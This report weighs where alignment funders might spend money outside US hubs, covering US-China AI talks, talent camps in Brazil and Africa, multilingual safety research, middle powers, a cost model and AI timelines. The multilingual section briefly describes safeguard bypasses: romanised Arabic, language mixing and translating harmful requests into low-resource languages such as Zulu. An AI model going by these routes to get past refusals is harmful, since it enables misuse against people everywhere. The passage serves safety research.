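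Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart the talks in May 2026. On 20 September, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, which did not cover chip controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Within days, the presidents accepted the alert system and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was due to meet by November, as reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Bessent later said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

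Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). According to the Chinese state news agency's vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump spoke against global rules for AI the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

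EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert. These details would matter if, for example, an agent built on a Chinese model broke into a hospital network in Ohio because of a fault in its training. American officials would have to decide quickly whether China had attacked them. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua warned in May about mistaking an accident for an attack, in an article summarised in AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. She thought a sweeping agreement unrealistic and proposed narrow steps, such as joint exercises and shared terms. Experts outside government can prepare both.

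### When safety means censorship

Chinese officials use the word 安全 for both safety and security, and have often used it to mean control of political content. The safety assessments in China's 2023 rules on generative AI were mainly meant to keep models from producing politically sensitive answers. HRIC (2026), a human rights group, cites a July 2026 report which found that political requirements had become more deeply embedded in China's technical standards for these models. A foreign donor who funds "safety" work in China could therefore end up improving censorship.

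Being selective about alignment projects only partly avoids this. Methods that make a model follow its developer's intentions more reliably also help a developer who intends to censor. If researchers can remove knowledge of pathogens from a model, they can probably remove knowledge of the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings too. Tests that detect when a model is deceiving its evaluators are much less useful to a censor, as are studies of whether a model behaves differently when it notices it is being tested.

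By "safety", Chinese leaders mean more than political control. CAICT's new categories include deception and loss of control, which would be poorly suited to finding forbidden opinions. Labenz thinks the cynical reading of Xi's speeches on loss of control is incomplete rather than wrong, which seems fair. A funder has to look at what each project measures, since they can't tell much from the word "safety" in its title.

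### Limits on foreign money and contact

Under a law in force since 2017, a foreign non-profit that wants to fund a group in mainland China must either register an office with the public security authorities, which requires an approved Chinese sponsor, or run a temporary activity of up to a year through a Chinese partner that files the paperwork. Exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities come under separate rules, so a visiting post at Tsinghua may be easier to arrange through a British university than through a Californian foundation. A funder would need a Chinese lawyer to confirm this.

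American law adds further limits. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of the safety association, is on the US Entity List, which restricts what people can export to it. These controls generally don't cover published papers, but they may cover unpublished software. In November 2026 the Commerce Department also moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Alignment funders often pay for researchers' cloud computing, and they should now check whether they may do so for a Chinese laboratory.

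Even legal contact can harm the people it is meant to help. Todd feared that a bad start to outreach in Chinese could provoke censorship. A researcher who seems to speak for an American movement might lose a promotion, or a government adviser might stop listening to them. A Chinese professor who has published widely on AI safety told Labenz that he hadn't read *AI 2027* because it was "too political". Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk assessment frameworks that the US alone had defined.

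Yet Yao, Xue and Fu have worked openly with foreigners for years and kept their influence. Yao signed joint warnings with Western scientists, and Xi praised his scientific work in a public letter. Their experience is little evidence of the risk to a doctoral student, because they were already eminent and because a student whose career suffered would be unlikely to appear in a foreign report. It would be safer for the funder to let Chinese researchers decide how visible a collaboration should be, and to accept it when they say no.

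### What an outside funder can still add

Funding more safety papers in China is probably not the best use of grant money. China already produces about 55 frontier safety papers a month, or 660 a year. Ten more researchers writing two papers each a year would raise that by about 3%, and Chinese universities might have hired some of them anyway. The Chinese state is also already setting standards without foreign grants.

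Funders can support useful research on Chinese open-weight models without sending money to China. A team in London can download K3, study its internals and measure how much retraining removes its safeguards. The team needs enough hardware for a very large model, but doesn't need permission from Beijing. It could then send its results, in Chinese, to Moonshot and to Zhou's working group before publishing them. Similarly, *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) urges policymakers to learn how people use Chinese open models before making policy about them. This work will become harder if China restricts future releases, which is a reason to start soon.

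English speakers' knowledge of China also has gaps. Labenz found no English coverage of the Tsinghua launch, and the talk about removing hazardous experts had no paper online in either language. American chemists overlook good Chinese papers, and alignment researchers may do the same. Two bilingual researchers could send frontier developers the best Chinese papers and also check Concordia's counts.

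The funder could also pay for meetings. The Tsinghua hub wants to send students abroad, and the studies of scientists suggest that a few months together can start collaborations that continue after the researchers part. Singapore may be the easiest place to meet, since it has already tested models with the Beijing academy and has a safety hub and a FAR.AI office. A funder who wants influence in China should count how many visitors return there.

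A small grant could support the talks between governments by bringing together Chinese and American engineers to rehearse an incident like the one in Ohio. They would have to decide what an alert should contain and which facts a company could share without revealing how its model works. Xiao and her colleagues have asked for such exercises, so the funder wouldn't need to persuade them.

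## Reports from countries without frontier developers, with Brazil, Africa and India as examples

A researcher in Beijing can meet the engineers who train Kimi, but São Paulo and Nairobi have no comparable developer. Indian companies such as Sarvam AI train language models, but none is near the frontier. People working on alignment in these places have to reduce risk without direct contact with a local frontier developer. They could find talented people whom the field would otherwise miss, study safety failures that only speakers of local languages would notice, or influence governments that help write international rules.

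### What became of olympiad contestants

The best evidence that talent in poorer countries goes to waste comes from mathematics. Every year, secondary-school students from around the world attempt the same six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, for up to 42 points. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. They checked who had earned a doctorate in mathematics and counted each person's mathematics publications and citations up to 2015.

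Olympiad scores predicted later success well. Each extra point was associated with a chance of earning a doctorate about one percentage point higher. Gold medallists with doctorates were fifty times as likely as graduates of the ten best doctoral programmes to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics.

Contestants from poorer countries achieved less than contestants from rich countries with the same scores.

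| Country's income in 2000 | Share of contestants | Share with a maths PhD, compared with rich countries | Publications | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11% | 15 points lower | 34% fewer | 56% fewer |
| Lower-middle | 23% | 10 points lower | 19% fewer | 32% fewer |
| Upper-middle | 18% | 4 points lower | 8% fewer | 17% fewer |

The gap in doctorates is the easiest to interpret. About 26% of contestants from rich countries earned a doctorate, and the gap implies about 11% for equally high scorers from low-income countries. The other percentages are rougher. Agarwal and Gaule measured output as the logarithm of one plus the number of publications, and treated a fall of 0.337 in that logarithm as a 34% fall in publications. The exact conversion is 29%, and for citations it is 43% instead of 56%. Even these figures describe publications or citations plus one, and the added one matters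 a lot because most contestants never became mathematicians.

Wasted talent may not explain the whole gap. Contestants in poorer countries may train harder for the olympiad, or enter it mainly to get into a good university, so contestants with equal scores could differ in ability or interest. Some may also have gone on to equally valuable work. Agarwal and Gaule looked up medallists' jobs and found that those from low-income countries were no more likely to hold academic posts outside mathematics, and not significantly more likely to have a visible job in industry.

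The study gives more support for looking for talent in India than in Brazil. In 2000 the World Bank classed India as low-income and Brazil as upper-middle-income, and contestants from Brazil's group did nearly as well as those from rich countries. The study also includes only teenagers whom somebody had already discovered, and many equally able teenagers in poor countries never reach the contest.

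Science olympiad medallists, at least, are easy to find. Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang estimate in *Finding Young Einsteins* that there are about 1,000 a year, so a funder could write to all of them. But *Invisible Geniuses* doesn't test any way of closing the gap. It suggests scholarships, places at top universities and stronger local research, but the first two often take students abroad.

### What the camps and fellowships report

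Condor Camp is a residential programme for Brazilian university students that first covered catastrophic risks in general and later concentrated on AI. After three camps in Brazil, its organisers sought money for one in South Africa on Manifund, a crowdfunding website. Their appeal, *AI Safety Camp South Africa Condor Camp*, reports that 4% of alumni had positions in AI safety, 23% had done some research in it, and 32% had shifted their careers towards it. The positions included a place on SPAR, a part-time mentoring programme, so not all were jobs.

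About 70% of the alumni surveyed responded, and those who had lost interest were probably less likely to reply. At the latest camp, 82% of participants thought they would have been unlikely to achieve similar outcomes without it. This is weak evidence of counterfactual impact, because it relies on guesses that participants gave to the organisers.

The students also already had good prospects. FGV, a prestigious Brazilian university, names seven of its students who attended one camp. Two FGV students later wrote a handbook on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work inside, and started a class on it. They would probably have had successful careers anyway, but they might not have taught interpretability in Rio.

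The South African camp had 24 participants in November 2024. Eight later applied for entry-level positions. All eight passed the first screening, and two reached later stages. Two participants worked on evaluations for AISI through a Cape Town group, and others founded AI safety groups at two universities. The number who saw funding as an obstacle to their careers rose from five to ten during the week, perhaps because they learned how few paid jobs there are.

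The camp cost $61,004, or about $2,500 per participant. If 4% of participants get positions in AI safety, as in Brazil, that is about $64,000 per position, or twice that per additional position if half of those people would have got one anyway. But the list of expenses seems to omit the permanent staff's salaries, which could be large. *Condor Camp Summer Program for Brazilian Students 2024*, from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), records a grant of $652,465 for the Brazilian programme.

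Condor also supported a student group in Rio that started in July 2023. Many of the results in *1 year update on ImpactRio* are places at further camps, workshops and conferences. For example, eleven people applied to Condor Camp and five got in. Five applied for research fellowships. A year is too short to expect many jobs. But if a student goes from the Rio group to Condor Camp and then to a course abroad, all three could report her as a success, and a funder who adds up their reports would count her three times.

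There is less information about ILINA, a Kenyan programme that trains young Africans to research catastrophic risks from AI. In Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, it seeks $12,000 per fellow and claims a "creditable record" of getting Africans into leading fellowships and organisations, but gives no numbers. A list of past fellows and their current jobs would take little work to produce and would make the claim much easier to assess.

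ILINA's coordinator, Cecil Abungu, shows that people can move abroad and still help those at home. According to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*, he studied law in Nairobi and at Harvard and is now a doctoral student at Cambridge. He uses the opportunities he evidently found abroad to create more for other Africans.

A Cape Town fellowship on cooperation between AI systems is meant to attract researchers to the city as well as train them. It costs about $20,500 per fellow, and Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* presents the city as cheaper than British and American hubs and easier for people who struggle to get visas. Researchers anywhere could use the test one fellow built to check whether AI agents can tell when it is appropriate to share private information, which is described in Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful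 Close*.

In 2026, Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a hackathon that gave teams in Latin America, Africa and Asia 48 hours to write a short research report, and 216 reports received scores. *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* shows that the two Brazilian hubs placed 4 of their 8 projects in the top fifth, the five African hubs 6 of 32, and the two Indian hubs 4 of 35. If every project had an equal chance of reaching the top fifth, the Indian hubs would still do this badly about one time in seven. So the scores are a poor basis for ranking countries, and they don't show how the projects compare with work from Berkeley.

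The Bogotá hub had 179 applicants for about 40 places and spent only $104 per participant. Its organiser concluded that the main limit was organisers' time, rather than talent or money. But the organiser worked unpaid and was seeking funding to work on the hub full-time, so funding could apparently provide more of that time. Supervision would be harder to secure with money, because Colombia's best technical researchers mostly live abroad.

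### Renan Araujo's warnings

Renan Araujo, who worked on Condor Camp, warned in 2023 that programmes like these could do harm. He had talked to dozens of organisers in low- and middle-income countries, and had seen how much their reputation suffered after November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. In countries such as Brazil, India and Mexico, professors and other experts told newcomers that AI safety resembled a doomsday cult and lacked rigour.

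Araujo worried that an official whose first meeting with AI safety advocates goes badly could easily turn to one of the many other groups that want to talk about AI, and that this choice could quickly become hard to reverse. He also thought outreach might speed up AI development. A Brazilian minister who hears that AI will soon be extremely powerful may conclude that Brazil needs to catch up, and more countries trying to catch up could intensify the race between the leaders.

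He had met people who found the arguments for AI safety convincing, left their countries for fellowships, and ended up at AI companies making AI more capable. He also suspected that the most talented students would find international opportunities without help. These problems partly offset each other, because a programme deserves neither credit nor blame for a student who would have joined OpenAI anyway.

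To reduce the risks, he advised organisers to start with a small course, get criticism from experienced people, and approach senior officials only after building a good record.

Araujo wrote in a hurry and listed several ways he could be wrong. Organisers might need to move faster, while people were interested and before other groups shaped the debate, or to pause, if their work did more to advance AI than to make it safe. His generalisations might also apply only to his own country. One reader replied that organisers could worry less about speeding up AI, since so many people already knew what it could do. Araujo agreed that the danger had shrunk, but still thought that careless outreach could send people into ineffective work or leave a lasting bad first impression.

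The reader's point has become stronger since then. Governments and companies now spend so much on AI that a camp for 24 students in Cape Town can hardly affect how fast it advances. The loss of talent to companies is harder to judge, because Condor's report doesn't give the number of alumni who work on making AI more capable. People who join a developer may also still work on alignment. The closing speaker at the Bogotá hackathon, for example, was a Colombian who does alignment research at OpenAI.

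Careless outreach can still put people off AI safety, and AI has made such outreach easier. The Bogotá organiser used AI agents to send personalised emails to about 50 professors, and let an inexperienced volunteer give an AI-generated talk on governance that was poorly received. The emails helped fill the hackathon, and the hub attracted judges from Google and UNESCO, so the overall impression was probably good. But if ten student groups sent such emails to the same 50 professors, the professors might soon start ignoring anything about AI safety.

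Whether Araujo's doubt about counterfactual impact is justified probably depends on the country. The olympiad results contradict it for low-income countries, where many of the most talented teenagers did not become mathematicians, but give it more support for Brazil. However, those contestants chose their careers decades ago. A gifted programmer in Bengaluru today can take free courses and apply to companies abroad, which have strong reasons to look for her. She may need less help finding a career in AI than finding one in alignment.

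### Safety failures in other languages

Talented people can move, but some research depends on knowing a language well. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024. They chose language-processing conferences and workshops, where they expected more linguistic variety than at the main machine-learning conferences. English-only safety papers outnumbered all the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Researchers studied English nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language. Afrikaans appeared in only one paper, along with about 30 other languages. Half of the English-only papers didn't mention which language they had studied.

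English-only tests can miss large failures. In results that Yong and colleagues reproduce, an open model called Vicuna scored 94 out of 100 for harmlessness in English, 37 in Hindi and 18 in Bengali. ChatGPT scored 99, 82 and 63. Vicuna's average over ten languages was 69, which would give Bengali speakers a false sense of safety. Both models are several years old, and newer ones may do much better. But of 20 leading multilingual models with technical reports, only 5 had reports describing both safety training and testing with deliberate attacks in several languages.

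People also write in ways that standard tests leave out. Some models refuse harmful requests in Arabic script but comply when someone writes Arabic in Latin letters, as many people do online. Mixing two languages in one sentence can also get past a model's safeguards.

In *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025), Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 gave more harmful answers in languages with less training data. They warn against simply translating English tests, because a dangerous request can become harmless or meaningless in translation. For one set of tests, they paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts and to label each harm as either universally recognisable or specific to a culture or its history.

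As a remedy, they trained a multilingual model to imitate a teacher model's refusals, and human reviewers found 78% to 89% fewer harmful answers to hostile prompts. The researchers work at Cohere, a Canadian company that builds multilingual models, and they recommend more funding for such work. Their result suggests that a willing developer can fix much of the problem from its own offices.

Most of these failures have little to do with catastrophe. A Bengali speaker who gets an abusive answer has good reason to complain, but the answer doesn't make losing control of AI more likely. Misuse is different, because an attacker can choose the language. Someone in London who wants help with a pathogen could translate the request into Zulu, so a gap in Zulu safeguards endangers people everywhere. A developer could translate all requests into English before screening them. The developer would need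 Zulu speakers to check the results, but a few good contractors might be enough.

Languages may be more useful for studying how safety training works. According to Yong and colleagues, training that makes a model less toxic in one language can carry over well to others, while training to refuse harmful requests often doesn't. A model that refuses in English but complies in Swahili may have learned to react to certain English phrases rather than to avoid the harm. Alignment researchers similarly worry that AI systems more capable than people might behave well only in situations like those people could check during training. A student in Nairobi could study this kind of failure by comparing an open-weight model's internal activity in English and Swahili. Her work would be far more relevant to catastrophic risk than another list of offensive words. Knowing Swahili would also help her notice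 when a strange answer was only a translation error.

### Whether middle powers can shape international rules

Middle powers, such as Brazil, India and South Africa, are countries that have some diplomatic weight but can't set the rules for AI alone. The argument for working with them is that international bodies often give every country a vote, while few governments have officials who understand advanced AI. A well-informed Brazilian negotiator could therefore affect an agreement that also covers the United States and China. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed a 40-member scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

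A small government can also sometimes get access with few resources. Kenya was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, although it had no institute of its own. One more Kenyan official who could interpret test results might noticeably improve the country's contribution.

This approach has had mixed results with nuclear weapons. Mexico led the negotiations for a 1967 treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America, and the five recognised nuclear powers eventually agreed to respect it. In 2017, 122 countries adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no country that has them has joined. An agreement to restrain frontier developers would be more like the 2017 treaty, because the countries that most wanted it would have the least to give up. India has more leverage than most countries without frontier developers because its market is so large.

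The opposing view is that middle powers should focus on their own interests. Brazil's government has few AI experts and must deal with fraud, changes in employment and dependence on foreign suppliers. If those experts spend two years on a treaty that the United States ignores, Brazilians gain nothing. Officials may also resent foreign donors who seem to care more about winning Brazil's votes than about its safety.

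Some African diplomats want a different agenda. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* describes a panel at which the Kenyan ambassador Philip Thigo moved the discussion from speculative futures to Africa's own concerns. By contrast, ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* invites projects that guide African policymakers to govern AI in line with AI safety objectives. Those objectives may also be good for Kenya, but a Kenyan official could reasonably ask who chose them.

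The two positions overlap on preparing for accidents and attacks. Criminals in Recife can use open-weight models, so Brazil has its own reasons to test them and report incidents. A funder could support that work without asking Brazilian officials to put other countries' interests ahead of Brazil's. But reporting incidents won't stop a company in San Francisco from training a dangerous model, so this is a smaller goal than the one that draws many people in AI safety to middle powers.

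### The summit in New Delhi

India had a chance to set the agenda in February 2026, when it hosted the AI summit that followed those in Britain, South Korea and France. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration that was mostly about access to AI, economic growth and social benefits. The main result on safety was the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools, benchmarks and good practices.

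Frontier developers and Indian companies also made voluntary commitments to share statistics on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. Neither commitment would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, and both had less to do with catastrophic risk than the frameworks developers had promised in Seoul. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the New Delhi summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

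This supports the view that middle powers will pursue their own interests when they can. But India did influence the developers. Less than a year earlier, Peppin and colleagues had complained that the Seoul commitments and other international safety efforts barely mentioned languages. At New Delhi, the companies made multilingual testing one of their two main promises, presumably because it mattered to the host. India could do the same for alignment if its officials cared as much about it. India has a safety institute, announced in 2025, and its researchers publish far more safety articles than they did in 2019, so a funder would have people there to talk to.

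### The appeal for Africa

In 2026 an organiser in Ibadan, Nigeria, argued that the AI safety field was neglecting Africa's 1.4 billion people. The organiser, who builds language tools for speakers of Yoruba, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, found that models trained on Western data often misread what West Africans say about mental distress. The organiser also warned that governments could use AI for surveillance where institutions are weak, and that African negotiators were helping to write international rules with little exposure to AI safety. The organiser claimed that about ten people at most were doing AI safety work in Africa, with almost no funding.

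Those last claims were too strong. A reader replied with a list of African organisations, and the organiser agreed that more was happening than outsiders could see. The five African hubs at Apart's hackathon produced 32 projects. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) describes a multi-year grant for an African hub on AI safety, peace and security in Cape Town. The hub's goals, listed in the University of Cape Town's *Impact & Outcomes*, include training more than 20 researchers from at least seven countries and influencing policy in at least two. These numbers are modest for a continent of 54 countries, but the hub will have existing work to build on.

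The appeal combines a claim about fairness with a claim about reducing risk. The fairness claim is that people whom AI could harm should have a say in how others develop it and get the same protection as people in rich countries. About one person in six lives in Africa, which is a strong reason to include Africans in decisions even if no African researcher lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

The claim about risk needs different evidence, because a large population doesn't show that a grant in Ibadan will change what a developer does in San Francisco. African countries have 54 of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly. Those votes could matter a great deal if an important AI agreement goes through the UN, but very little if the United States and China settle it between themselves. Surveillance by an African government could ruin many lives without making AI more likely to escape human control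 elsewhere. Someone who counts the lasting loss of democratic institutions as a catastrophe would give such surveillance more weight.

These claims also justify different spending. A funder concerned with fairness might pay for technical advisers to African negotiators, or press Google to test a medical chatbot with Hausa speakers before hospitals in Kano use it. Google should probably pay for those tests itself, since it would profit from the product. A funder concerned only with catastrophic risk might fund the Nairobi student who studies why refusals fail in Swahili, but would have to compare her project with the best ones from Tokyo, Bogotá and Berkeley.

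## A decision model for a funder with limited money

A funder who has to choose between the Nairobi student, a group in Tokyo and a team in Berkeley needs to put all three on the same scale. A simple formula covers the main ways in which work in a place could reduce risk:

value per dollar = (*R* × *p* + *L* + *T* + *I* − *H*) ÷ *C*

*R* is the value of the research if it reached everyone who could use it, and *p* is the chance that it reaches them. *L* is influence on local developers and the local government, *T* is the value of the talented people a project finds, and *I* is the extra value gained when ideas return from abroad and are better received. *H* is the expected harm and *C* is the cost.

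Everything except the cost needs a common unit, and a convenient one is a year's work by an average alignment researcher in Berkeley, allowing for the usual chance that developers ignore it. If a course in Nairobi recruits an equally good researcher who works on alignment for five years and would otherwise have done something unrelated, *T* is 5.

*R* and *p* multiply because an excellent result does nothing if no engineer reads it. The other terms are separate because a project can be useful without producing research. A briefing for officials in Brasília might have an *R* of zero, but if it has a 2% chance of leading to a testing rule worth 50 years of research, its *L* is 1.

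Each term counts only impact that would not have happened without the funding, so a student who would have joined the field anyway adds nothing to *T*. Research that developers adopt on its merits already counts under *R* × *p*, so *I* should include only the extra attention an idea gets because it comes from abroad.

The harm depends a lot on the audience. 80,000 Hours thinks field-building does harm much less often than good, because people tend to ignore advice that doesn't suit them and rarely give up on AI safety after one bad impression. But it accepts that people who never got involved are hard to survey, and that the most capable people may be the easiest to put off because they have high standards and good alternatives. So a mediocre talk to thirty students might have an *H* near zero, while the same talk to a minister's chief adviser could do more harm than the rest of the project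 does good.

A project's cost should include the time other people spend on it. If a funder's staff spend 40 hours, at $100 an hour, checking a $20,000 grant in an unfamiliar country, the grant costs $24,000. A supervisor's time matters even more, because she could have spent it on her own research.

Most of these numbers will be guesses. The formula is still useful for finding out which guess the decision depends on.

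### Moving money until the next dollar does equal good

If the next $100,000 would do more good in Tokyo than in Berkeley, the funder should move it to Tokyo. As the best projects there get funded, the remaining ones are weaker, so the funder should stop moving money once another $100,000 would do as much good in Berkeley as in Tokyo. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* applies this rule to years as well as areas, so the funder should also compare spending the money now with keeping it until 2028.

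The rule favours some spread across places if returns diminish. *Concave and convex altruism* shows that when money has the same diminishing effect in two causes, a funder does best by splitting the budget equally between them. For example, suppose a programme's value is the square root of its budget in millions of dollars. Giving $4 million to one city produces 2 units of value, while giving $2 million to each of two cities produces about 2.8.

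Places differ in how well they suit the work, and other funders have already spent money in them. The logarithmic formula used earlier for researchers also works for money. If *a* measures how well a place suits the work, total spending there by all funders should be proportional to *a*. Suppose other funders spend $100 million a year in the main hubs and $1 million in Japan, and a new funder has $10 million. In this invented example, the best way to divide the $10 million depends heavily on *a*.

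| How much better the hubs suit the work | Best total for Japan | New funder's share for Japan |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times | $5.3 million | $4.3 million |
| 50 times | $2.2 million | $1.2 million |
| 200 times | $0.6 million | nothing |

Nobody knows whether the right number is 20 or 200, and the low spending in Japan can't settle it.

Someone with only $200,000 should probably give it all to the best unfunded project, because that amount hardly changes the value of the next dollar anywhere. Dickens (2016), in *How should a large donor prioritize cause areas?*, argues that even large foundations should concentrate on a few causes, because returns in the best ones are unlikely to fall fast enough to justify spreading. He writes about causes, but his argument also applies to countries if Berkeley has many good projects waiting for funding.

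Returns may also rise before they fall. *is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that diminishing returns may be less common than people assume, and don't guarantee that the next dollar does more good in a neglected cause. The Japanese groups could be an example. Koskinen estimates that they need at least $426,000 to clear their operational bottlenecks. He says they would need a different plan if they got only that much, and that the current plan works best with $1.5 million to $3.2 million. If he is right, giving Japan $100,000 for fairness might be a worse use of money than giving it either nothing or $2 million. A funder should also ask to see the plan for $426,000.

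### A researcher in Tokyo or in the United States

According to the Japanese organisers' figures, a researcher costs $60,000 a year in Tokyo and $105,000 to $140,000 in the US. A funder therefore gets more for its money in Tokyo if a researcher there produces more than 57% of the value of a US researcher who costs $105,000, or more than 43% of the value of one who costs $140,000.

Two disadvantages could bring it below that. A newcomer in Tokyo may do weaker research because few people there can supervise her, and developers may be less likely to hear about her findings. The table multiplies these two effects and leaves out outreach for now.

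| Quality of research compared with the US | Same chance of reaching developers | Three quarters of the chance | Half the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Three quarters | 75% | 56% | 38% |
| Half | 50% | 38% | 25% |

If only one disadvantage applies and it reduces the value of her work by a quarter, Tokyo is still the better choice. If both apply and each reduces it by a quarter, she produces 56% as much, which is just too little to beat the cheaper American post. If each reduces it by half, Tokyo is clearly the worse choice. An experienced researcher with her own contacts would probably be near the top left of the table, because the studies of distance found that people who already know each other lose less by living apart.

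The cost figures matter as much as the quality of the research. Adding $30,000 per person for computing and travel, as before, raises the threshold to between 53% and 67%. If a good engineer in Tokyo turns out to cost $105,000, she has to produce 75% to 100% as much as the American.

Outreach can make up part of a shortfall. Suppose the researcher at 56% spends one day a week explaining alignment to Japanese officials, so her research falls to 45%. To match the cheaper American post, that outreach has to be worth about 12% of a researcher's year in Berkeley, or a little over six weeks. It might be worth far more than that if it leads even one official to change how Japan tests models, but it is worth less if fifty meetings produce only polite agreement.

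The funder could also pay her to move. The next table assumes that moving has a one-time cost of $20,000 and immediately raises her research quality and her chance of reaching developers to the American level. It also includes a three-month visit to Berkeley, which costs $20,000 and raises both to 90% of that level. All these assumptions are invented.

| Option over three years | Cost | Equivalent years of research in Berkeley | Cost per equivalent year |
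|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Tokyo | $180,000 | 1.7 | $107,000 |
| Move to the US | $335,000–440,000 | 3.0 | $112,000–147,000 |
| Stay in Tokyo, with one visit | $200,000 | 2.4 | $82,000 |

The visit looks best because the funder pays for it once and she keeps the contacts for three years. If the visit raised both figures only from 75% to 80%, the cost per equivalent year would be $104,000, barely less than if she stayed in Tokyo.

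A low cost per year can still mislead a funder who has found only one good person. Moving her to the cheaper American post costs $155,000 more over three years and adds 1.3 equivalent years, or about $118,000 per extra year. If the next best project costs more than that per equivalent year, the funder should pay for the move, even though staying is cheaper per year of research. But a move takes a Japanese speaker away from Japan, and she may not want to go or may not get a visa.

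People can also move the other way. Koskinen says he has spoken to dozens of people in the field who would rather live in Japan than in the US or London if they saw a realistic way to get funding. Someone who has spent three years in Berkeley and wants to live in Tokyo would bring her contacts and could supervise beginners. If she would accept a Tokyo salary, funding her may be the best value for money of all the options compared here.

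### How large a returning idea has to be

Here are invented probabilities for the four steps of the reimport argument. Each assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

- Japanese researchers take up an idea that Americans neglect: 40%.
- They add something important to it: 30%.
- Their version reaches American engineers who could use it: 30%.
- Those engineers adopt it because it is foreign, when they would have ignored an equally good American version: 10%.

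Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.36%, or about one in 280. None of them looks hopeless alone, which may be why the argument is more convincing in conversation than in writing.

Suppose the programme in Japan costs $600,000, enough for ten researcher-years at $60,000 each. For reimport alone to justify that cost, the prize would have to be worth at least as much as spending $167 million on the next best option. That sum is more than the roughly $150 million that Coefficient Giving's team gave away in 2025, and it would pay for about 1,200 to 1,600 researcher-years in the US.

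The required prize changes very quickly with the guesses. Here all four steps have the same probability.

| Chance of each step | Chance of all four | Prize needed to justify $600,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | $1.5 million |
| 50% | 6.3% | $9.6 million |
| 30% | 0.8% | $74 million |
| 20% | 0.16% | $375 million |

Doubling each of the four original guesses would make the chance 16 times as high, and a prize of only about $10 million would then be enough. Reasonable people could easily disagree by that much. Estimating each step separately could also make the combined chance too low, because a striking result would be more likely both to reach Americans and to impress them.

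But the programme doesn't have to depend on reimport alone. If the research, talent and influence in Japan are already worth $540,000, returning ideas only need to supply the last $60,000, and a prize of about $17 million would be enough. If the programme is worth $600,000 without returning ideas, the funder doesn't need the reimport argument.

The 10% is the most doubtful figure. The experiments on abstracts found no advantage for foreign work, so the true figure for alignment could be close to zero, in which case no realistic prize would be large enough to justify the programme. A funder relying on reimport should therefore run the small trial of foreign author labels before paying for the programme.

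### When the important decisions come

A course in a new country may take five years to produce experienced researchers, while a researcher near a developer can finish a result before the next model comes out. Whether funding the course or the researcher is worth more depends on how soon very powerful AI arrives, and forecasters disagree about that by decades.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

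The biggest reason they changed their minds was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics also question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it relies on.

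Other forecasts are much later. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that beats a top-tenth professional at nearly all non-physical work without costing more than five times as much. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If it does, that expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, said 2047. Lifland and colleagues' white-collar milestone is at least as demanding as this definition of AGI, so definitions don't explain most of the gap.

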